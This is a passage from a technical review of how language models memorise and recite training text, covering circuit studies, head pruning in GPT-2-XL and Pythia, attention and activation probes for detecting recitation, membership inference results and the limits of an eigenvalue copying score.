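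Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, returned to GPT-Neo 125M with finer tools. They treated the model as a network of about 32,500 connections between its heads, MLP layers, inputs and outputs, and searched for circuits, small sets of connections that account for a behaviour. From about 16 million Wikipedia passages in the training data, they kept the 4,047 whose last 50 tokens the model recited exactly. They then shortened each prompt until the model's continuation left the memorised text, and built two tasks around this point:

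- **Starting.** One prompt stops just before the token that would lead the model onto the memorised path. The other is a similar text that the model has not memorised, but after which it predicts that same token.
- **Continuing.** Both prompts share the same beginning. One then has the memorised token, and the other has the token that the model preferred.

For each task, the team estimated from gradients how much each connection mattered. They then looked for the smallest set that reproduced at least 85% of the difference between the two prompts. If $b$ and $b'$ are the whole model's results on the two prompts and $m$ is the result with the circuit, the measure is

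$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m - b'}{b - b'}.$$

A circuit of 141 connections, or 0.43% of the total, scored 0.95 on the starting task. On the continuing task, a circuit of 14 connections scored 0.98. Random sets of the same size scored close to zero.

The circuit found for starting a recitation transferred to the continuing task, where disrupting its 141 connections cut the share of correct memorised tokens from 97% to 13%. The circuits found for continuing did much worse on the starting task, where the one with 14 connections reached a faithfulness of 0.41 and the one with 141 reached 0.73. Lasy and colleagues infer that the mechanism that starts a recitation can also sustain it, but that the reverse is not reliably true.

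Stopping recitation was also easier than causing it. On web pages from Common Crawl, disrupting the 14 connections reduced the share of correct memorised tokens from 90.5% to 4.5%. Restoring the connections after the model had diverged from the memorised text raised that share only from 5.2% to 23.8%. The same disruption worked on code and emails, although the team had found the circuit in Wikipedia passages.

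The choice of prompts limits what these circuits can show. In one starting pair, the memorised passage has a full stop after "is a South Korean fencer", but the model prefers "who". The other prompt describes a South Korean sprinter, and the model puts a full stop there without having memorised the text. Transferring vectors from the second prompt to the first may carry over only a preference for a full stop.

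The continuing task has a similar weakness. In one pair of prompts, the model predicts "hockey" after "is a Pakistani field" and "who" after "is a Pakistani politician". A model that had never seen the article would probably make the same predictions. The two prompts differ only in their last token, so a circuit could pass the test by transmitting that token's identity.

The team was wary of a circuit with only 14 connections and checked it by replacing the other activations with zeros or averages. The circuits then largely failed. Such replacements can put a model into unnatural states, so this failure is not decisive, but it shows that the circuits depend on the specially matched prompts. The team verified only circuits with less than 5% of the connections. For one version of the starting task, it found no circuits that small, only two with 6% and 17% of the connections.

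### Attention as associative memory

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro (2026), in *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories*, start from the theory that attention heads can themselves store text. An associative memory returns an item when it receives a cue. A head does something similar when its query matches the key at some position and it returns the value from there:

$$\text{output} = \sum_j A_j v_j, \qquad A_j = \frac{e^{q \cdot k_j}}{\sum_m e^{q \cdot k_m}}.$$

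The further the best-matching key outscores the others, the closer an attention head's output is to that position's value. Suppose there are 100 positions and one key outscores each of the other 99 by 2. That position receives only 7% of the attention, so the output is a blend of many values. If the gap is 7.6, it receives 95% and the output is almost exactly that position's value. This concentration is called softmax saturation.

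So far, the head can only retrieve what is in the prompt. To contribute text from training, it has to turn the attended token into a different one, and the OV circuit can store such pairs. Let $x_1, x_2, \dots$ be cue directions of length 1 at right angles to each other, and let $y_1, y_2, \dots$ be directions that raise the logits of the tokens to be recalled. A head can store the pairs as

$$W_O W_V = \sum_m y_m x_m^\top.$$

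When the head attends to $x_3$, every term but one is zero, so the head writes $y_3$. Each head of GPT-2-XL passes its information through 64 numbers, so it can hold at most 64 such pairs with independent outputs, though multiple heads together can hold more.

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro cite theoretical results from Mahdavi and colleagues (2024) and Dana and colleagues (2024) that memorisation capacity grows with the number of heads. They acknowledge that the theory behind their account concerns attention-only transformers and doesn't directly extend to models with MLP layers, normalisation and a residual stream. Capacity results also describe what heads could store, and training may store the text in other parts of the model.

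MLP layers are an obvious alternative. Leaving out constant terms, the layer's output is

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_n f(a_n \cdot x)\, c_n,$$

where $f$ is a nonlinear function. Each $a_n$ works like a key and each $c_n$ like a value, but here both are weights, so the layer can hold cues and their continuations without finding either in the prompt. However, an MLP layer sees only one position. If the cue consists of several words, attention has to bring them together first. This would fit the frozen-head experiment, in which a model stored new text in its MLP layers and relied on existing heads to run.

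### Removing most of the heads in GPT-2-XL

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro tested what happens to recitation when a model loses heads that it doesn't need for a language benchmark. They gave every head a gate that is either open or closed, left all the weights unchanged and trained only the gates. The training minimised

$$\max(0,\; L_{\text{pruned}} - L_{\text{full}}) + \lambda \sum_h g_h.$$

The first term penalises any rise in the loss above the full model's loss. The second term penalises open gates. Here $g_h$ is a smooth version of the gate for head $h$, between 0 and 1, and $\lambda$ sets how strongly the training favours closing gates. The final set of gates is the one that gave the best result on a batch of eight texts during 1,000 training steps.

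They did this once with WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and once with LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage. As a control, they removed the same number of randomly chosen heads five times and averaged the results. The memorised sequences came from each model's training data. A sequence counted as reproduced if the model, given its first k tokens, wrote the next k exactly.

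Each cell in the table below gives the WikiText value before and after pruning, with the average for random pruning in brackets. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.

| Model | Heads removed | WikiText perplexity | Reproduced, k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 729 of 1,200 | 10.08 → 9.16 (146.82) | 5,590 → 315 (140) | 5,540 → 473 (330) | 4,800 → 1,103 (910) |
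| Pythia 2.8B | 396 of 1,024 | 7.56 → 7.32 (18.30) | 20,000 → 4,726 (5,365) | 20,000 → 2,875 (4,326) | 20,000 → 4,770 (4,661) |
| Pythia 6.9B | 374 of 1,024 | 6.90 → 6.73 (17.20) | 20,000 → 4,221 (4,905) | 20,000 → 3,500 (4,751) | 20,000 → 4,202 (4,310) |

With k at 32, GPT-2-XL lost 91% of its recitations while its predictions on WikiText improved. LAMBADA led to the removal of fewer heads and a smaller reduction:

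| Model | Heads removed | LAMBADA perplexity | LAMBADA accuracy | Reproduced, k = 16 | k = 32 | k = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2-XL | 558 of 1,200 | 25.97 → 25.09 (91.38) | 61.3% → 61.5% (20.1%) | 5,590 → 1,334 (140) | 5,540 → 1,133 (330) | 4,800 → 2,200 (910) |
| Pythia 2.8B | 249 of 1,024 | 17.35 → 17.51 (33.24) | 74.9% → 75.4% (36.2%) | 20,000 → 8,094 (7,981) | 20,000 → 6,995 (7,326) | 20,000 → 10,414 (11,661) |
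| Pythia 6.9B | 244 of 1,024 | 14.80 → 14.95 (29.40) | 78.1% → 77.6% (41.0%) | 20,000 → 8,500 (10,302) | 20,000 → 7,222 (7,503) | 20,000 → 11,101 (11,320) |

Random pruning reduced recitation about as much as selected pruning did in the Pythia models. With k at 32 in the first table, Pythia 2.8B lost 86% of its recitations with selected pruning and 78% with random pruning. The selection mainly preserved benchmark performance rather than identifying heads that specialise in memorised text. This is unsurprising because the gates were never trained with memorised text as a target. Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro likewise infer that memorisation is spread across the attention mechanism, because the selected heads differed between WikiText and LAMBADA. But the results would look the same if MLP layers stored the text and the model needed many heads to retrieve it.

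The random baseline for GPT-2-XL also contains a discrepancy. Both tables give averages of exactly 140, 330 and 910 reproduced sequences, although one condition removed 729 heads and the other 558. Three identical averages from different random draws would be very unlikely, and the Pythia counts differ between the tables. The paper doesn't explain the match. At least one set of figures may have been copied by mistake, so comparisons with random pruning are safer in the Pythia models.

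The tables also report each pruned model's performance only on the benchmark that guided its pruning. WikiText perplexity can improve because the model has adapted to Wikipedia at the expense of other text. The memorised sequences come from general web pages for GPT-2-XL and from a mixture of sources for Pythia. Without perplexity on ordinary passages from those sources, it is hard to tell whether a pruned model has lost memorised text in particular or has become worse in general outside the benchmark.

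### Saturation, agreement and logit margins

Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro use saturation to explain why pruning reduces recitation. They propose that memorised text makes many heads attend sharply to the same positions, that the heads' combined output then makes one token overwhelmingly likely, and that pruning weakens this signal. They tested this in two models, using the heads selected on WikiText. In these tests, a case of saturation is a position at which a head gives more than 95% of its attention to a single token. Entropy measures how widely a head spreads its attention.

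| | Pythia 2.8B, before | after | GPT-2-XL, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases of saturation per active head, memorised text | 22,400 | 15,125 | 33,845 | 23,565 |
| The same, other text | 15,990 | 12,386 | 19,185 | 17,836 |
| Average entropy per head, memorised minus other text | -0.13 | -0.04 | -0.02 | +0.10 |
| Logit margin, memorised text | 8.79 | 3.60 | 7.68 | 3.86 |
| Logit margin, other text | 2.01 | 1.86 | 2.02 | 1.76 |

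Before pruning, memorised text caused 1.4 times as much saturation as other text in Pythia and 1.76 times as much in GPT-2-XL. After pruning, the ratios fell to 1.22 and 1.32. The remaining heads also spread their attention more widely. Their average entropy on memorised text was 3.65 in Pythia and 3.53 in GPT-2-XL, compared with 2.08 and 1.27 for all heads before pruning. In GPT-2-XL, the entropy difference between memorised and other text changed sign, although memorised text still caused more saturation.

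The team also counted how often saturated heads shared the same most-attended position. Before pruning, they did so much more often on memorised text than on other text. After pruning, the gap was much smaller. But the count includes only heads above the saturation threshold, and fewer heads exceed it after pruning. The team hasn't determined how much of the change is due to having fewer heads to count.

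The logit margin is the difference between the two highest logits. A margin of 8.79 makes the top token about 6,600 times as likely as the runner-up, while 3.60 makes it about 37 times as likely. Memorised text lost much more of its margin than other text, which suggests that pruning did more than lower the model's general confidence. However, the average covers every generated token, and once a pruned model leaves the memorised passage, it produces ordinary text with an ordinary margin. The lower average could therefore be a result of the lost recitation as well as a cause.

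Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro call their evidence correlational. They did not change saturation directly to test whether recitation followed, and they did not match their comparison texts for predictability. When Huang and colleagues checked memorised passages by hand, they found that many contained templates and repeated phrases. In such passages, an induction head should attend sharply to an earlier position, and several heads should attend to the same one. Saturation and agreement between heads could therefore indicate that the model is copying from the prompt, even if it has also memorised the passage.

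Attention to the first token is another possible explanation, which the paper doesn't discuss. Many heads attend there when they contribute little to the output, and in some of Xu's models more than half of all heads attended mainly there. Such heads are saturated and agree with one another perfectly. They may also be among the easiest to remove without raising perplexity. If memorised text makes more heads inactive in this way, saturation and agreement would be high even if those heads retrieved nothing. Repeating the counts without the first position would test this. A classifier that uses attention patterns could detect memorised text under either explanation, because it only needs a correlation.

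### Storage, trigger and dependence

As a hypothetical example of how these results could fit together, suppose a model recites the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone*. An early head attends to rare words such as "Dursley" and "Privet" and adds information about them to a later position. An MLP layer has learned to respond to that combination by writing a vector that favours "thank you very much". Heads in later layers carry some of this information to the positions where the model is generating text, and other components track grammar and punctuation.

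In such a model, the early head is part of the trigger and the MLP weights store the phrase. The output also depends on the later heads, which may perform the same function for any text. A gradient analysis could single out the early head, training with frozen heads would show that the MLP layer stores the phrase, and bypassing the later heads would stop the recitation. The three experiments would therefore appear to locate the same memory in different places.

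Of the five studies, the frozen-head experiment gives the best evidence of where memorised text is stored, because it controlled which weights could learn the text. It suggests that the MLP layers are the main store in a 160-million-parameter model trained repeatedly on the text. It doesn't rule out some storage in attention, which the comparison with the control model suggested. Experiments that remove weights are less conclusive. When Huang and colleagues removed 0.1% of the neurons in GPT-Neo's MLP layers, the average recited length fell to 4 of 50 tokens, and altered prompts recovered only 11 to 14. But the model often wrote repetitive text after those prompts, so the removal may have damaged general abilities as well as the stored passage. Methods that edit weights according to the curvature of the loss may also remove more than the memorised text.

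A prompt can trigger recitation without matching the memorised text exactly. Pythia 6.9B still continued the Dursley sentence as in the book when "number four" in the prompt was changed to "number ten", or "Privet Drive" to "Oak Street", but it wrote a different ending when "proud" was changed to "glad". Huang and colleagues also replaced the internal vectors at single positions in a prompt with vectors from random text. This changed some memorised tokens but not others. A closing bracket, for instance, depended on the opening bracket. The trigger is therefore spread over several words and affects only part of the passage, while ordinary language modelling fills in the rest.

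Lasy and colleagues propose that a compact circuit triggers recitation, while the text is stored across the model. This would explain why disrupting a few connections stops a recitation but the text is hard to remove. Altered prompts can recover supposedly forgotten passages, which also fits their hypothesis. The circuits are weaker evidence, because some of the matched prompts may have tested ordinary word choice rather than memorisation.

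The bypassing and pruning studies mostly concern dependence. Both show that a model needs attention to recite long passages exactly, and that it can lose some attention without scoring worse on certain benchmarks. Neither tested whether the stored text was gone. Pruning leaves the remaining weights unchanged, and Chowdhury and Batista-Navarro warn that longer prompts, sampling or deliberate extraction might still recover the training data.

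This also resolves much of the conflict between findings about early and late layers. Gradients and comparisons with a control model point to early layers, where the model may recognise the cue and store part of the continuation. Bypassing attention can't test that claim, because the model can't write coherent text without attention in an early layer. It can still write fluently without attention in a later layer, so researchers can see when it stops reciting a passage exactly. But the studies used different models, passages and prompt lengths, so their results may not all describe one mechanism.

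## Can attention patterns show that a model is reciting?

A recitation detector can work without locating where a model stores a text, as long as some internal signal differs between memorised passages and other text. The signal appears while the model processes a passage, so the detector requires running the model and scores passages instead of heads.

To build a detector, researchers label a set of passages, for example as memorised or not. They run the model on each passage and record either the attention weights or the activations, which are the intermediate values its components compute. They then train a small classifier to predict the labels from these records. Given the record for a new passage, the classifier returns a label or a probability. It learns whatever separates the groups in its training set, which may be memorisation but may also be topic, layout or predictability.

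### Guessed text and recalled text

In *Guess or Recall?*, Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025) trained convolutional neural networks, which are best known for recognising images, on the attention weights of three Pythia models. For each 64-token passage from the models' training data, every head produces a 64 by 64 table of attention weights, which a network can process like an image. Repeated text appears as a diagonal line, and a line break appears as a vertical bar because many later tokens attend to it.

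The team sorted the passages into three categories:

- **Non-memorised.** Given the first 32 tokens, the model does not reproduce the next 32 exactly.
- **Guess.** The model reproduces them, but they are largely predictable from the first half. The passage follows a template that repeats or counts upwards, or its two halves score at least 0.5 on one of two measures of overlap. One measure counts shared runs of three words, and the other uses the longest series of words that appears in both halves in the same order.
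- **Recall.** The model reproduces them, and neither condition for a guess applies.

One guessed passage is a list of software libraries in which each line repeats the same long path with one word changed. It occurs five times in the training data. A recalled passage, from an article about the pilot of a crashed Germanwings plane, occurs 783 times.

A detector that treats both kinds as memorised will partly learn to recognise repetition within the passage. It would then flag text that a model copies from its prompt, and its users might conclude that copying heads store training data. For example, Pythia 6.9B correctly continued a list of medical abbreviations before it had trained on that list, so flagging the continuation as memorised would be a false alarm.

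The classifiers separated the three categories well. The usual measure is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of passages given a label that deserve it) with sensitivity (the share of passages deserving a label that get it):

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{sensitivity}}{\text{precision} + \text{sensitivity}}.$$

The recall category had the lowest F1 score of the three, 89.0%. With an older taxonomy, which Prashanth and colleagues proposed in 2024, the lowest score was 64.7%. That taxonomy divides memorised passages into those with more than five copies in the training data, those that follow a template, and the rest. The classifiers mislabelled a third of this last group, most often as templated passages. Dentan and colleagues conclude that memorising a text after only a few exposures does not involve a distinct attention mechanism and may be an illusion.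 Huang and colleagues had reached a similar view by reading such passages.

The two F1 scores are not directly comparable, because the older taxonomy has four categories and the new one has three. Rescaled so that chance is 0% and perfection is 100%, they are about 84% and 53%, so a large gap remains. The team also compared 54 taxonomies and adopted the one with the highest score, but the second-best reached 87.7% using only the template rule, so the exact overlap threshold matters little. The conclusion about rare texts is less secure, because the classifiers used only attention weights, and two kinds of memorised text could differ in the MLP layers without differing in attention.

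Anyone who has the passage can also work out all three labels without a classifier. The run that produces the attention weights also produces a prediction at every position. If the top prediction is correct at each of the last 32 positions, greedy decoding would reproduce the text. The rules that separate guess from recall use only the text.

The attention classifier could be more useful for monitoring model output, when there is no original text to compare it with. Under greedy decoding, a model's output always matches its own top predictions, so checking those predictions can't show whether the model is reciting. But the team trained and tested the classifiers on passages from the training data, and ordinary model output may differ from the non-memorised human text in that data.

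### Which layers and heads carry the signal

Pythia 12B has 36 layers of 40 heads, so each passage produces 1,440 attention tables. Dentan and colleagues merged the tables within each layer by taking the maximum or the average over the heads. Their results can therefore identify layers but not individual heads.

To find out what the classifiers relied on, the team computed which attention weights would push a classifier towards the correct category and not the others. For guessed passages, the signal was strongest in layer 6, where diagonal lines linked later tokens to similar text in the first half. For recalled passages, it was strongest in the last layer, in attention from each token to the few tokens just before it. For non-memorised text, the classifiers relied more on the middle layers.

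These maps suggest another reason why earlier studies disagreed about early and late layers. Dentan and colleagues examined the passages in which Stoehr and colleagues had found an important early head, and 54% were computer code, which has a regular syntax and is often guessable. The head may matter mainly for such text. Menta and colleagues stopped recitation by bypassing late layers, which fits the signal for recalled text.

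However, the maps show which weights helped a classifier, not which ones the model needs. The team didn't ablate any attention and tested only one family of models. Heads also commonly attend to the preceding few tokens in ordinary text, so this pattern alone isn't evidence of recitation.

In *Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*, Lian, Cai and colleagues (2026) traced memorisation to a few heads in Stable Diffusion, which generates images by removing noise step by step. They scored heads by how much their attention changed when the model received a text prompt. Suppressing the three highest-scoring heads in an early layer made the output much less similar to the training image, while suppressing the three lowest-scoring heads made almost no difference. These heads connect an image to a separate prompt, so the result is only weak evidence about heads that attend to earlier text in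 a language model.

### Probes on activations

In *Detecting Memorization in Large Language Models* (December 2024), Slonski reported a detector that read activations in Pythia 1B. Slonski paired each of 100 texts that the model had memorised, including speeches, licences and nursery rhymes, with a text of similar style and length that it had not memorised. A single neuron in the layer 10 MLP separated the two groups' tokens with 99% accuracy.

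Slonski then used another neuron from that layer to label two million tokens from a collection of mostly web text, half as memorised and half as not, and trained probes on them. Probes are small classifiers that read a model's activations at one layer. They reached 99.9% accuracy, which measures their agreement with the neuron that supplied the labels. A probe could also have learned that memorised tokens tend to come from licences and speeches, so a test on matched texts is more informative. Accuracy on that test was still close to 100%.

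The same method produced probes for repetition, also with nearly perfect accuracy. Slonski found that the heads that attend to repeated text are often not the best ones for detecting repetition. The suggested reason is that a head focused on the repeated token discards much of the context. For example, an induction head that copies "sat" may write much the same vector as any other head that makes "sat" more likely. Another head might keep more information about the passage, including that it has appeared before.

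The two probes also responded differently when the text was already in the prompt. In this test, Pythia 1B processed speeches that it had memorised. The scores run from 0 to 100 and come from the last layer:

| Text placed before the memorised speech | Memorisation probe | Repetition probe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6 | 2.5 |
| Five versions rewritten with synonyms | 47.2 | 44.6 |
| Five exact copies | 40.8 | 100 |

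The probes therefore distinguish copying from recitation to some extent, but the surrounding text can skew their scores. When five memorised speeches came before one that the model had not memorised, the new speech's memorisation score rose from 0 to 25 over its first 20 usable tokens, although the model's predictions hardly changed.

Stock phrases caused other errors. Slonski inspected 1,000 sequences that the probe classed as memorised even though the model predicted them poorly on average. Most were templates with a few variable words, and 18% were disclaimers or calls to action such as "Click here to". Training new probes with labels that accounted for prediction error reduced the average score of the misclassified tokens from 0.91 to 0.27, while the average for correctly identified tokens fell only from 0.94 to 0.82.

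Recognising a text also differs from being able to recite it. When Slonski inserted a full stop after every word of a memorised text, the model predicted the next word much less well, but the probe usually still detected the text as memorised. Later work uses such signals to intervene. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) uses one direction in the activations to detect memorised text and another to suppress it, with a calibrated gate controlling when to apply them.

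### Inferring membership from attention

Membership inference tests whether a text was in a model's training data, not whether the model can recite it. Dentan and colleagues cite an estimate that models memorise up to 1% of their training data. If so, a perfect membership detector would flag at least 99 texts the model can't recite for each one it can.

Detectors are usually judged by their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen training text (a member) scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data (a non-member). Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

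*AttenMIA* (Zaree, Al Mamun and colleagues, 2026) uses attention alone to detect whether a text was in a model's training data. Some of its inputs measure how attention changes from one layer to the next. Others measure how it changes when the researchers delete tokens, replace them or put unrelated text in front. A small neural network learns from these measurements to separate texts from the training data from other texts.

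On MIMIR, a benchmark drawn from Pythia's training collection, the Pile, the detector found an average of 47.8% of members while wrongly flagging 1% of non-members. It found 91% to 96% of members in GitHub code but only 4% to 7% in general web pages. The GitHub test was fairly easy, since the model's average prediction error alone gave an AUC of 0.86 to 0.88, and its members and non-members probably differed in ways that had little to do with attention.

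It is also unclear why the detector works. Zaree and colleagues say in one place that deleting tokens changes attention more for members than for non-members, and in another that attention is more stable for members. A classifier can learn either pattern, but the two statements imply different accounts of memorisation.

Zaree and colleagues also used the detector to rank passages that GPT-2 had generated from short web prompts. Its scores correlated at 0.48 with the passages' similarity to the original web pages, compared with 0.32 for the best alternative. One top-ranked example continues an alphabetical list of countries from "Eritrea" to "Estonia" and "Ethiopia". A model could write much of this list without having memorised the original page.

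*Neural Breadcrumbs* (Makhija, Arivazhagan and colleagues, 2025) reports the best-controlled result. It used a version of MIMIR in which members and non-members can share up to 80% of their 13-token sequences, which makes the groups hard to tell apart. Tests based on the model's output performed at about chance on Wikipedia, medical papers and posts from the technology forum Hacker News, with AUCs between 0.47 and 0.54. The paper's detector had AUCs between 0.59 and 0.90, mostly above 0.8. It combined attention with activations and with predictions read from each layer, so the result doesn't show how well attention works alone.

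A further test used copies of the texts in which another model had replaced about 15% of the words. The detector recognised only 13% to 27% of the altered members. This suggests that it responds to exact wording, because a topic detector should have recognised more of them. But replacing words can also make a text less natural, which could change the model's activations even for text it has never seen.

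The results for LLaMA 7B raise the more serious possibility that the classifier learned some difference between MIMIR's members and non-members that doesn't depend on training exposure. MIMIR labels a text as a member if it belongs to the training portion of the Pile, but Meta's list of LLaMA's training sources includes neither the Pile's medical papers nor its Hacker News posts. LLaMA's web crawl may contain some of the same pages, but there is no obvious reason for it to contain members more often than non-members. The classifier's AUC for LLaMA was still 0.80 on the medical papers and 0.85 on Hacker News, the latter higher than for any of the Pythia or GPT-Neo models.

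Work on other membership tests also gives reason for caution. Hayes and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Limits of Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Large Language Models*, found that strong attacks stayed below an AUC of 0.7 in practical settings. Many decisions about individual texts varied so much with the random choices made in training that they were statistically no better than a coin flip.

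### Matched controls and unseen models

A detector of recitation needs comparison texts that are as predictable as the memorised ones. Slonski's pairs match style and length, and Dentan and colleagues use a separate category for guessed text, which removes many predictable passages from the recalled group. Neither method fully matches predictability. For example, a stock legal phrase may be easy to predict even if it doesn't repeat anything in the prompt, so it could count as recalled under their rules.

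As with extraction tests, a model or checkpoint that never saw the texts would be a stronger control. If the same classifier still separated "memorised" from "non-memorised" passages in that model, it would be detecting a property of the passages rather than memorisation. The LLaMA results were not designed as such a control but come close to one, and the detector does not pass it.

These studies offer little evidence that a detector trained on one model would work on another. Zaree et al. and Makhija et al. trained a classifier on most of the texts in a dataset and tested it on the rest, using the same language model for both. This shows that the method can work on several models if researchers retrain the classifier for each one. But retraining requires texts known to be in the model's training data and texts known not to be, which an auditor often lacks. The convolutional networks have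 one input channel for each layer of the language model, so they must be modified to accept data from a model with a different number of layers.

The probes also may not transfer to new kinds of text. Slonski left code out of the large collection used to train them because patterns in code differ so much from those in ordinary text. An auditor would have to test such a detector on code before relying on it there.

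### False alarms when recitation is rare

Most tests use equal numbers of memorised and non-memorised passages. In practice, recitation is much rarer, which greatly increases the share of alarms that are false. If a fraction $\pi$ of passages are recalled, and the detector flags a fraction $s$ of these and a fraction $f$ of all others, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}.$$

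The three-category classifiers of Dentan and colleagues correctly labelled 127,876 of 144,000 recalled cases, so $s$ is 88.8%. They labelled 6,079 of 144,000 non-memorised cases as recalled, so $f$ is 4.2%. Suppose that an auditor checks 10,000 passages, of which 100 are recalled and the rest are not memorised:

- The detector flags about 89 of the 100 recalled passages.
- It also flags about 418 of the 9,900 others.
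- Of the 507 alarms, only 17.5% are correct.

If one passage in 1,000 is recalled, about 2% of the alarms are correct. The 1% in the main example is on the high side, because the figure for memorised text is an upper estimate and includes guessed passages. The classifiers also labelled 6.5% of guessed passages as recalled, which would add false alarms.

The error rates are only approximate. The 144,000 cases combine predictions from classifiers with different settings, amounts of training and language models, and the team deliberately limited the training. An auditor could train one classifier for longer or require a higher score before raising an alarm. For 90% of alarms to be correct when 1% of passages are recalled, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.1%, roughly one fortieth of the rate in the study, with no loss of sensitivity.

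The result can also depend on the measure. *Probe Choice Changes Canary-Memorization Verdicts* (2026) describes three cases in which tests of memorisation in a fine-tuned model disagreed. An auditor who changes the measure would therefore have to re-estimate the error rates.

If the auditor has the original texts, an extraction test on the 507 flagged passages would remove all 418 false alarms, because the model by definition cannot reproduce passages it has not memorised. The auditor could also run that test on all 10,000 passages and find the 11 that the detector missed. If the detector is monitoring new output with no original to compare it with, someone would have to search for the source of each flagged passage. More than four in five of those searches would be for text that the model had not recited.

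## Can an eigenvalue screen detect recitation of training text?

The eigenvalue copying score cannot show whether a model will recite a particular passage. Each head has a single score that is the same for every prompt, but recitation depends on the passage as well as the model. Pythia 6.9B can finish the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* but cannot recite most of its training data, and its heads have the same scores whichever passage it is given. If an auditor ranked passages by these scores, they would all tie, giving an AUC of 0.5, which is no better than guessing.

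A screen could still be useful if it identified models that tend to recite, or heads that help them do so. But a model can learn to recite a text without any change in its scores. When Huang and colleagues trained only the MLP layers of Pythia 160M, the model still memorised new sequences. Its attention heads and embeddings did not change, so a score computed from those weights would be the same before and after training.

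Attention heads may also store some text, but the score depends mainly on a part of the OV table where stored sequences almost never appear.

### A stored sequence lies off the diagonal

Suppose a head has stored the sequence A, B, C. When it attends to A, it raises the logit of B, and when it attends to B, it raises the logit of C. Each effect is an entry in one token's column and another token's row, so it lies off the diagonal. Because the eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal, these entries contribute nothing to the numerator of the score. The only exception is a doubled word, as in "very very", where a token follows itself.

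If C also leads back to A, the head's table is

$$P = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix},$$

with the tokens in the order A, B, C. Applying $P$ three times brings every token back to itself, so each eigenvalue satisfies $\lambda^3 = 1$. The eigenvalues are 1 and $-0.5 \pm 0.87i$. They add up to 0, and the score is 0.

Without the link from C to A, the table becomes

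$$N = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

Applying $N$ three times gives zero for every token, so all the eigenvalues are zero. The score is then $0/0$, which is undefined.

A head can also mix copying with a stored sequence. The table $I + 2P$, where $I$ is the identity matrix, raises each token's own logit by 1 and its successor's by 2. Its eigenvalues are 3 and $\pm 1.73i$, so the score is

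$$\frac{3}{3 + 1.73 + 1.73} \approx 0.46.$$

An auditor might interpret this as moderate copying, although every token promotes its stored successor more than itself. Combining copying with the chain instead of the cycle is even more misleading:

| Head's table | Eigenvalues | Copying score | Effect of attending to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| $I$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | A +1 |
| $P$ | 1, -0.5 ± 0.87i | 0 | B +1 |
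| $N$ | 0, 0, 0 | undefined | B +1 |
| $I + 2P$ | 3, ±1.73i | 0.46 | A +1, B +2 |
| $I + 2N$ | 1, 1, 1 | 1 | A +1, B +2 |
| $-I + 2N$ | -1, -1, -1 | -1 | A -1, B +2 |

The heads in the last two rows store the same chain with the same strength, yet their scores are 1 and -1. Making the chain a thousand times stronger would not change either score, because all the chain's entries are on one side of the diagonal, which makes the table's eigenvalues equal to its diagonal entries.

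Few entries in a trained head are exactly zero, so the score would rarely be undefined, but tiny entries could determine it. Adding a link of one millionth from C back to A gives $N$ three eigenvalues of size 0.01 and a score of 0. Putting one millionth in each diagonal entry instead gives a score of 1. In both cases the head behaves almost exactly as it did before.

Real text returns to common words such as "the", so the links from each token to the next form loops. A loop of two or more tokens produces eigenvalues that cancel in the score's numerator but enlarge its denominator, which pulls the score towards zero. Untrained heads also score close to zero, so a low score wouldn't distinguish a head that has memorised text from one that has learned nothing.

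Even the complete list of eigenvalues can't identify a text. Storing the sequence backwards swaps the table's rows and columns, which leaves its eigenvalues unchanged. Replacing the tokens with others that have the same pattern of links also leaves them unchanged.

### Skip-trigrams and what they can store

The off-diagonal entries in trained models contain traces of the training data. Elhage and colleagues describe the heads of a one-layer model in terms of skip-trigrams, patterns in which an earlier token and the current token together make a third token more likely. For example, "Israel … K" raises the logit of "nes" because the model has learned part of "Knesset", the name of Israel's parliament. The QK table determines how strongly "K" attends to "Israel", and the OV table has a large entry in the column for "Israel" and the row for "nes".

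Many skip-trigrams make sense only to someone who already knows the phrase. Elhage and colleagues suggest typing them into a search engine and looking at the autocompletions. For instance, they think a link between "Lloyd" and "Catherine" probably refers to Catherine Lloyd Burns. A head with such entries can still have a high copying score, because it also uses much of its capacity for copying.

A skip-trigram is still much less than a recited passage. A token's column in the OV table is the same whichever position attends to it, so a head that attends to "Dursley" throughout "thank you very much" always raises the same words in the same proportions. It can make all four words more likely, but it cannot favour "you" after "thank" and then "very" after "you".

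A head that attends to the current token could supply the word order by linking "thank" to "you" and "you" to "very". But if it attended to those words equally in every text, it would also add the same amounts to the logits after them. To recite a particular sentence, a model has to combine information from several tokens, which it can do with several heads or with MLP layers.

This also limits a more targeted weights-only test. An auditor with a candidate passage could look up the OV entries that link each word to the next. Unlike the eigenvalue score, the result would depend on the passage. But a large entry linking "thank" to "you" would mostly reflect ordinary English. An unusual pair such as "Israel" and "nes" would be more informative, though the model could have learned it from many different documents.

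### Heads that favour memorised capitals

Researchers have looked for heads that contribute to recall by giving models prompts that contradict what the models learned in training. In an early example, *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) told models that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for the capital of Poland. The answer "London" comes from the prompt, while "Warsaw" comes from the weights.

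The team built 62,992 such prompts from 248 countries. Pythia 1.4B gave the memorised capital 43% of the time and the one in the prompt 26% of the time. It favoured the memorised capital more for countries that appear often in its training data. The weights, and therefore the copying scores, were the same for every prompt.

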